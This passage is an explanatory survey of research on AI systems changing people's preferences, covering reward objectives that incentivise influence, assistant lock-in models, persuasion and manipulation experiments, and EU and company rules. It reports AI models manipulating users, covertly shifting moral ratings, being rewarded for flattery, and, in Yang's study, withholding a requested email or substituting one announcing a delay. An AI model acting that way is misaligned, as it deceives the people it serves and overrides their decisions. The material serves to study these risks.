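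Shortening the horizon can make things worse, though, because some influence raises scores at first and lowers them later. Suppose a reader scores an honest article at 10 and a misleading headline at 15, but once misled she trusts the site less and scores everything at 4. If only one step counts, the misleading headline is better, with 15 against 10. If two steps count, misleading her at once gives 15 + 4 = 19, less than the 20 from two honest articles. With a fixed end date, the best policy would still be to mislead her on the last day, when losing her trust can no longer lower later scores. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

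A longer horizon may allow other kinds of influence, such as getting users addicted, which a system can't learn if it optimizes only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is rewarded at horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not at shorter or longer ones, so no horizon length is safe in general.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how much longer the user would watch in that session. The system made only one choice at a time, but the length of the session also depended on later recommendations. If designers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as one that plans the whole session.

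### Eight ways of keeping score

If no horizon is safe, designers could instead change whose preferences do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | What happens to Bob | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | The system converts him if three or more steps count | It rewards making people easier to satisfy |
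| Final reward | Those he ends up with | The system converts him even if only one step counts | It ignores everything he wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Those he starts with | The system leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | It can lock people in, or push them into lives they come to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had by then if the system had done nothing | The system leaves him alone | It can't help him develop better preferences than he would have had anyway |
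| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | The system leaves him alone | It rules out teaching, and may leave the system with little to do |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, with only one step counting | The system leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he is one | It allows clickbait, and a system that can't plan is less useful |
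| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | It depends on which set they choose | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still lead people away from the chosen set |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | The system leaves him alone | It often permits only inaction |

Several of these resemble standards that philosophers and economists have proposed for judging changes in people. Final reward is close to the rule that a nudge is acceptable if people are glad of it afterwards. Both judge a change by the preferences people have after it, which makes final reward the most open to abuse. Privileged reward includes theories based on what a person would want if she were fully informed.

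Natural shifts reward lets people change their minds but gives the system no credit for changing them. Although this looks like the best compromise, the system would still make Derek a poet. He would keep his ambition if the system did nothing, so the reward scores every step by that ambition, including the steps at which he is miserable. For the same reason, the system would recommend clickbait, since a reader who had never been misled would go on giving misleading headlines high scores.

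Most of the table also depends on what counts as the system doing nothing. This is clear enough for a chatbot that nobody opens. For a social network, doing nothing could mean showing posts in order of time, showing them at random or not existing at all, and people's preferences would develop differently in each case. Carroll and colleagues concede that their baseline for the clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary.

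### Giving every possible self a veto

The last objective in the table is the most cautious. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) selects one of these policies that can't be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. It never compares the size of scores across reward functions, so rescaling them makes no difference. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's requirement that people approve of a nudge both before and after it.

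The objective works well in Taylor's case. The assistant may encourage Taylor to cook or to teach, because every future self Taylor might become prefers either career to being stuck. Unlike a rule against influencing anyone, the objective allows some influence.

In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 by his original preferences, while showing him a single conspiracy theory scores −80. The rule therefore forbids showing him one, which is what most people would want. But the system must do nothing whenever inaction is the uniquely best policy by even one of the reward functions a person could have, whether or not there is a good reason to hold back. The more ways a person could change, the more reward functions there are that could rule out action.

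The list includes versions of the person who will never exist. Suppose a health assistant could teach Bob to distrust all doctors but never does. The distrustful Bob is still a possible version of him, and would rather the assistant did nothing than remind Bob to get a check-up, so the reminder fails the test. We could remove that version from the list on the grounds that only manipulation could produce him, but then we would be deciding which preferences should count, and the test was meant to avoid that decision.

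Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can do nothing that is unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. That is sensible advice for some systems, but doing nothing can also leave people worse off. A teacher could not teach if she needed the approval of every person her pupils might become.

### The same numbers for corruption and exercise

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will give her energy, or leave her alone, which will keep her tired. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies these ratings even to times when she is tired.

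These are exactly Bob's numbers. The actions, the scores and the way one state leads to another are all the same, so the two cases are mathematically identical. Yet many people would like the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. Now imagine one system that might meet either of them. Any objective that looks only at the numbers will do the same thing in both cases, so it will do the wrong thing in one of them. (Not everyone will agree about Diana. Carroll and colleagues point out that she may have every right to stay on the couch, but that disagreement isn't about the numbers either.)

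A model that included the facts that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but they doubt that designers could find and represent everything that matters. Someone choosing an objective for a personal trainer can think about exercise, but a social network influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once, and its designers can't work out in advance which of those changes would be like Bob's and which like Diana's.

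Using a single reward function that takes the person's cognitive state as an input, as Stigler and Becker did with musical skill, doesn't help either. The formula then never changes, but somebody still has to decide what score it gives when Bob would love what he used to hate, and that decision can't be made by calculation.

### Training practice in 2024

Carroll and colleagues also asked which of the eight objectives developers were in effect using in 2024. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over many steps came closest to real-time reward, but most recommender systems in use optimised only one step ahead, which is closer to myopic reward.

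Developers trained chatbots partly by showing people several answers and asking which they preferred. If each word counts as a step, this resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. An answer can therefore score well by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information. If a whole answer counts as a single step, the same training resembles myopic reward. If developers first learned what a user wants and then trained a chatbot on long simulated conversations, they would be using something like initial reward.

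These comparisons are loose. They assume that the system can tell a person's state of mind and that people in the same state change in the same ways. Without such assumptions, the scores mix judgements from different people in different states of mind. Carroll and colleagues expect this mixture to create influence incentives too, but less predictable ones.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) still describes training on human feedback as arguably the most common approach, but it also describes a shift towards personal assistants that remember past conversations and keep updating their picture of the user. If developers trained such an assistant on one person's satisfaction over many months, they would be using real-time reward with a long horizon, the case where the theorem gives most cause for concern. If they trained it on tasks that a computer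 can check, such as whether a program runs, the score wouldn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the assistant would gain nothing directly by changing them.

### Assistants that pull people towards their past

In the model that Tomašev and colleagues propose, an assistant doesn't need an incentive to hold people back. It does so simply by serving the values it has on record. They represent a person's values as a point in space, *V*, and the assistant's record of them as another point, *M*. The values that would suit current social conditions are a third point, *E*, which moves as society changes. Leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, each step works like this:

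- The record moves a fraction λ of the way from *M* towards *V*, as the assistant learns about the person.
- The person's values move a fraction *w* of the way towards *E*, as she learns from experience.
- They also move a fraction α of the way towards *M*, because she relies on an assistant that reflects her past values back to her.

If society changes at a constant speed, she ends up a fixed distance behind it. In these equations, the assistant multiplies that distance by 1 + α/λ. If α is 0.3 and λ is 0.05, so that the assistant influences her strongly and updates its record slowly, she ends up seven times as far behind as she would without it. If it updated its record completely at every step (λ = 1), she would be only 1.3 times as far behind.

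In the equations, after a sudden change in society and with *w* at 0.1, she gets halfway to the new values in 7 steps by herself and in 41 with the assistant. She eventually reaches them because the record follows her, so lock-in in this simplified version is a long delay rather than permanent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend assistants that adapt as people change. They also warn that nobody may notice the problem. In the model, people use an assistant more when its record matches their values better, so a person and her assistant can agree completely while both fall further behind society.

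These results come from equations and simulated people, and the size of α is an assumption. The model is useful mainly because it shows that an assistant could hold people back even if its designers had removed every incentive to influence them.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, raise a more basic difficulty for scoring by initial preferences. Drawing on research in psychology and economics, they argue that people often form preferences while someone is asking about them. Patients, for example, view a treatment more favourably when told how many people survive it than when told how many die, though the odds are the same. If so, designers who measure Bob's preferences before training may already have influenced them. Kanwal and Tran also argue that a system that structures how people interact is never neutral, which makes it even harder to define inaction.

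They propose that designers stop aiming at fixed preferences and guide how preferences develop, keeping the changes coherent, well informed, free of manipulation, empowering and acceptable to the person on reflection. This would give different answers for Bob, the conspiracy theorist, and Diana, since only Bob has been misinformed. But each requirement brings back an earlier dispute. Bob may approve of his new outlook on reflection, and someone still has to decide which influences are manipulative.

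Tomašev and colleagues avoid such disputes by assuming in their model that people are better off the closer their values are to *E*. That may be reasonable when, say, a new technology makes old habits useless. But *E* describes whatever fits the society people live in, so in a dictatorship those who adopted the official values fastest would do best and dissidents would do badly. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity.

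## What experiments show about AI systems and people's values

Bob, whom a recommender turns into a conspiracy theorist, and the people whose assistants hold them back are hypothetical examples from mathematical models. Researchers have also tested AI systems on real people and found clear effects, but these are not always changes in what people want, even when a study describes them that way.

### Beliefs, priorities, values and choices

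Suppose Ann gets a job offer in another city and talks it over with a chatbot. The conversation might change her beliefs, for example by teaching her that rents there are high. It might change her momentary priorities, so that salary matters more to her for the next hour, or her lasting values, so that she cares more about her career for years. It might also change her choice, either through one of these changes or just because the chatbot drafted an acceptance letter and she sent it.

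A change in lasting values comes closest to what economists mean by a change of tastes. It is also the hardest to measure, because researchers have to follow people over time and ask them about more than one situation.

### Persuasion about policies and donations

The largest of these persuasion experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covered almost 19,000 conversations with about 6,900 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the proposals and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points and the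 AI systems raised it by about 13. Among people who started out opposed, 48 percent ended up in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. So the AI systems seem to have won largely by supplying more information, which suggests that many participants changed their beliefs about a policy rather than what they wanted from it. A voter who comes to support a sugar tax after reading ten claims about tooth decay may care about children's teeth as much as before, and she is better informed only if the claims were true.

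In another of their experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. This shows that the influence extends to choices, but not why people gave. A donor may have learned something about the charity or briefly felt generous.

Google DeepMind researchers studied manipulation by the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, finance or health with the model, while a control group read slanted information cards. The model had a hidden goal in both chat conditions. In one, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other, they told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants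 could act on their new opinions, in some tasks by committing money.

The model changed participants' beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success. This makes it hard to judge from a transcript how much a conversation has changed someone. We also cannot conclude that manipulation caused these changes, because the same conversation can contain fair arguments.

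### Five-minute conversations about right and wrong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After rating each scenario, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the scenarios once more.

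| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

(Only 26 of the 47 had given any scenario a rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for a stricter one.)

These figures are hard to interpret as evidence of lasting influence because the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where ratings tend to drift anyway. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Someone who gave the manager an 8 may have been in a harsh mood, and her next rating will probably be closer to her usual view. This effect is called regression to the mean. The average for the neutral conversations can hide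 it, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out.

Teng and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting the neutral scenarios into those initially rated above 5 and those initially rated below 5. Straight after the conversations, ratings had changed significantly for the scenarios the chatbot had argued about but not for either neutral group, so the immediate effect is probably real.

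The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the following two weeks, the neutral scenarios that had started above 5 fell significantly, while the ones the chatbot had argued down stayed roughly where they were. Teng and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two groups was narrowing. To find out how much of the effect remained, they would have to compare the total change from the first rating to the last in scenarios that started at similar levels, which they don't report. They report that an overall persuasion score was still higher than the control score after two weeks, but that score counts any movement towards the middle as a success for the persuasive chatbot, while in the control condition such movements offset each other.

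Even a lasting change in these ratings might not be a change in values. The chatbot had instructions to raise considerations such as the pressure someone was under or whether the harm could be undone. A participant who comes to think the manager was probably under pressure from his family may be applying the same values to different beliefs about the facts. The effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved was also small and inconsistent, which is a little surprising if their values had changed.

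### Priorities that shift and then return

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values more directly. Its 200 American participants each gave written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether a person should take a better-paid job in another city when his partner would rather stay. After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about what mattered to them in life. For the second dilemma only, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before giving their advice. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

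The questionnaire asks people to rate how much they resemble described characters, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average answer, since someone who answers 5 to everything has the same priorities as someone who always answers 3. They then compared personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, with social ones, such as tradition and caring for others.

After the conversations, participants' priorities had shifted towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those of the group that only read. This is a small to medium effect (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), and it was similar for all three chatbots. Most of the shift came from participants giving more importance to things like success and status, and they didn't report caring much less about other people. By the third dilemma, which they worked through without AI, the difference from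 the reading group had almost disappeared.

This looks like a change in momentary priorities, and the researchers describe it that way. It could still matter, because people often consult a chatbot just before they decide something. If Ann accepts the job during the hour when salary seems most important, she may still be living in another city long after her priorities have returned to normal. But the study doesn't show that this happens, because the researchers didn't score whether participants' advice favoured the personal or the social side.

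The cause of the shift is also unclear. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that chatbots express the values of Western, educated and rich populations. But the participants who talked to a chatbot also spent about four minutes longer on the task, so the extra thinking may have caused the shift, perhaps by helping them notice how much the person facing the dilemma had at stake.

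### Conversations outside the laboratory

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?* by having AI models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The risk to beliefs would be severe if the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, as would the risk to value judgements if a user trusted only the chatbot to tell him right from wrong.

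The most common severe risk, the risk to beliefs, appeared in only 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. However, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

These figures measure the potential for distortion, not harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but none of distorted value judgements. That last result is weak evidence that people's values are safe, because the method detects distortion only if the user reveals it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had slowly changed would probably have nothing to report.

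Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average, which would be a concern if developers trained chatbots on such ratings. In another test, with invented prompts, the researchers used a model of human preferences, of the kind developers use in training, to choose among Claude's possible answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make risky answers much more or less common.

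Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product, and it used its own models to do so. The findings about ratings are unflattering to the company, and the researchers published their classification prompts so that others can apply them to rival chatbots. But outsiders can't check the private conversations the results depend on.

### Choices that change without a change of wants

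Recommender systems reach huge numbers of people, but it is hard to tell from their records whether anyone's tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. During the campaign, users behaved differently, and the recommender learned from their behavior. After the campaign ended, the recommender kept showing them different content, and they stayed more engaged with the platform.

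The experiment points to a change in the recommender rather than in these users' tastes. The recommender may also have discovered things that users would have enjoyed all along. Someone looking only at what they watched might still conclude that the campaign had given them new tastes. Ann's music lessons raised the same difficulty, because a record of her hours couldn't show whether her tastes had changed or only her skill.

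An assistant can also change what people do by carrying out a different decision from the one they made. In an experiment reported in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), 360 participants managed an imaginary investment in a startup. They first used an AI assistant with scripted replies to write a letter supporting the investment. When another investor pulled out, they all decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, in keeping with their earlier enthusiasm. Forty-five of the 60 sent it, including 11 who said they still wanted to cancel, so for at least these 11 the assistant changed what they did without changing what they wanted.

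The script is plausible. Yang also had six real AI models help a simulated founder prepare to take a company public. At the end, the founder decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 attempts, the models wrote the requested email only 9 times. They withheld it 45 times, and 36 times they wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead. So models sometimes hold people to what they used to want, even when nobody has asked them to.

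Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models with simulated users and found a different kind of resistance to what users want. Anthropic's models did best overall at supporting users' control over their own lives, but worst at accepting a user's odd values, such as a love of palindromes. The tests show how the models behave, but not whether real users would give up such values.

### Telling an improvement from a shift

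Even if a study did find a lasting change in someone's values, we would still have to ask whether it was a change for the better. Researchers could look at whether she endorses it later, whether it survives her learning how it came about, and whether she can reverse it. The studies of moral ratings, priorities and everyday conversations offer only partial evidence on these points:

| Study | Later endorsement | Awareness of the influence | Reversibility |
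|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Not tested | Inferred from how likeable and convincing people found the chatbot | Ratings taken again after two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested, though people's opinions of the chatbot did not predict who shifted | Priorities measured again one task later |
| Sharma and colleagues | Seen only when users volunteered regret or approval | Seen only when users mentioned it | Not tested |

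Some of Claude's users expressed regret about sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, because they later felt that the words weren't their own. But most of those who had come to believe in conspiracies with Claude's encouragement kept believing in them. Among the rated conversations, those with signs of distorted beliefs also received more approval than average, while those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements received less. Checking whether people later endorse a change can therefore identify users who regret sending a message, but not someone in Bob's position, who is glad to have been shown what he takes to be the truth.

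Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues concluded from this that participants hadn't noticed the influence, but that doesn't follow, because a participant might notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and like it anyway. A better test would have been to tell participants what the chatbot's instructions were and then let them rate the scenarios again. If the ratings had returned to where they started, the influence would have been covert in Colburn's sense. If they hadn't, participants might have been persuaded by good reasons, or they might just have stuck with their last answer, like the patients who kept the type of care already ticked on their form after doctors explained the trick.

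Reversibility, meaning that people can reconsider when they hear the other side, is easy to confuse with fading, but it matters more. The shift in priorities in Rahman and colleagues' study faded within minutes, which makes it less worrying but doesn't show that it was bad. A lasting change isn't necessarily good either, since the effects of both education and addiction can last.

One experiment could test all three. Researchers could take a single moral scenario and toss a coin for each participant to decide whether the chatbot argues for strictness or leniency, regardless of the participant's first rating. This would also control for regression to the mean, because ratings would drift in the same way in both groups. A month later, the researchers could explain what they had done, let everyone read the best arguments on both sides, and ask for a final rating. If the people the chatbot had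 made stricter and the people it had made more lenient stood by their new views with equal confidence, their endorsement would be poor evidence for either view, because the coin toss would have determined which view they endorsed.

A month is a practical length for such a study. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. A similar trial could also track participants' values, and would be closer to how people use assistants than a single conversation of five or ten minutes.

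### What the rules on manipulation test

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways.

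So the Act tests both the method and the result, and the requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. The chatbot that argued about the manager and his relative hid its aim from participants, but a slightly different moral rating is hardly a significant harm. A firm that used the same methods to persuade pensioners to hand over their savings would be much more likely to break the law. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines manipulation mainly by its harmful results. But they count any attempt to get round a person's reasoning as a harm, even if it fails, partly because a developer can observe a model's methods before release but not the damage.

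AI companies' policies on influence use different tests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It treats an influence as suspect if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing it or would expect the person to be upset on finding out. This is close to Colburn's account of covert influence, and the chatbot that hid its aim would probably fail the test. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that an assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2025, is concerned with whether a model is powerful enough that someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

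The company policies can cover cases that the Act doesn't, but the companies write them and can change them. The policies would also be hard to apply to the chatbots that Rahman and colleagues studied. People who talked to those chatbots cared more about success for a few minutes afterwards, but the chatbots had no instructions to favour any value and no hidden aim to disclose, and as far as anyone knows, nobody suffered significant harm.
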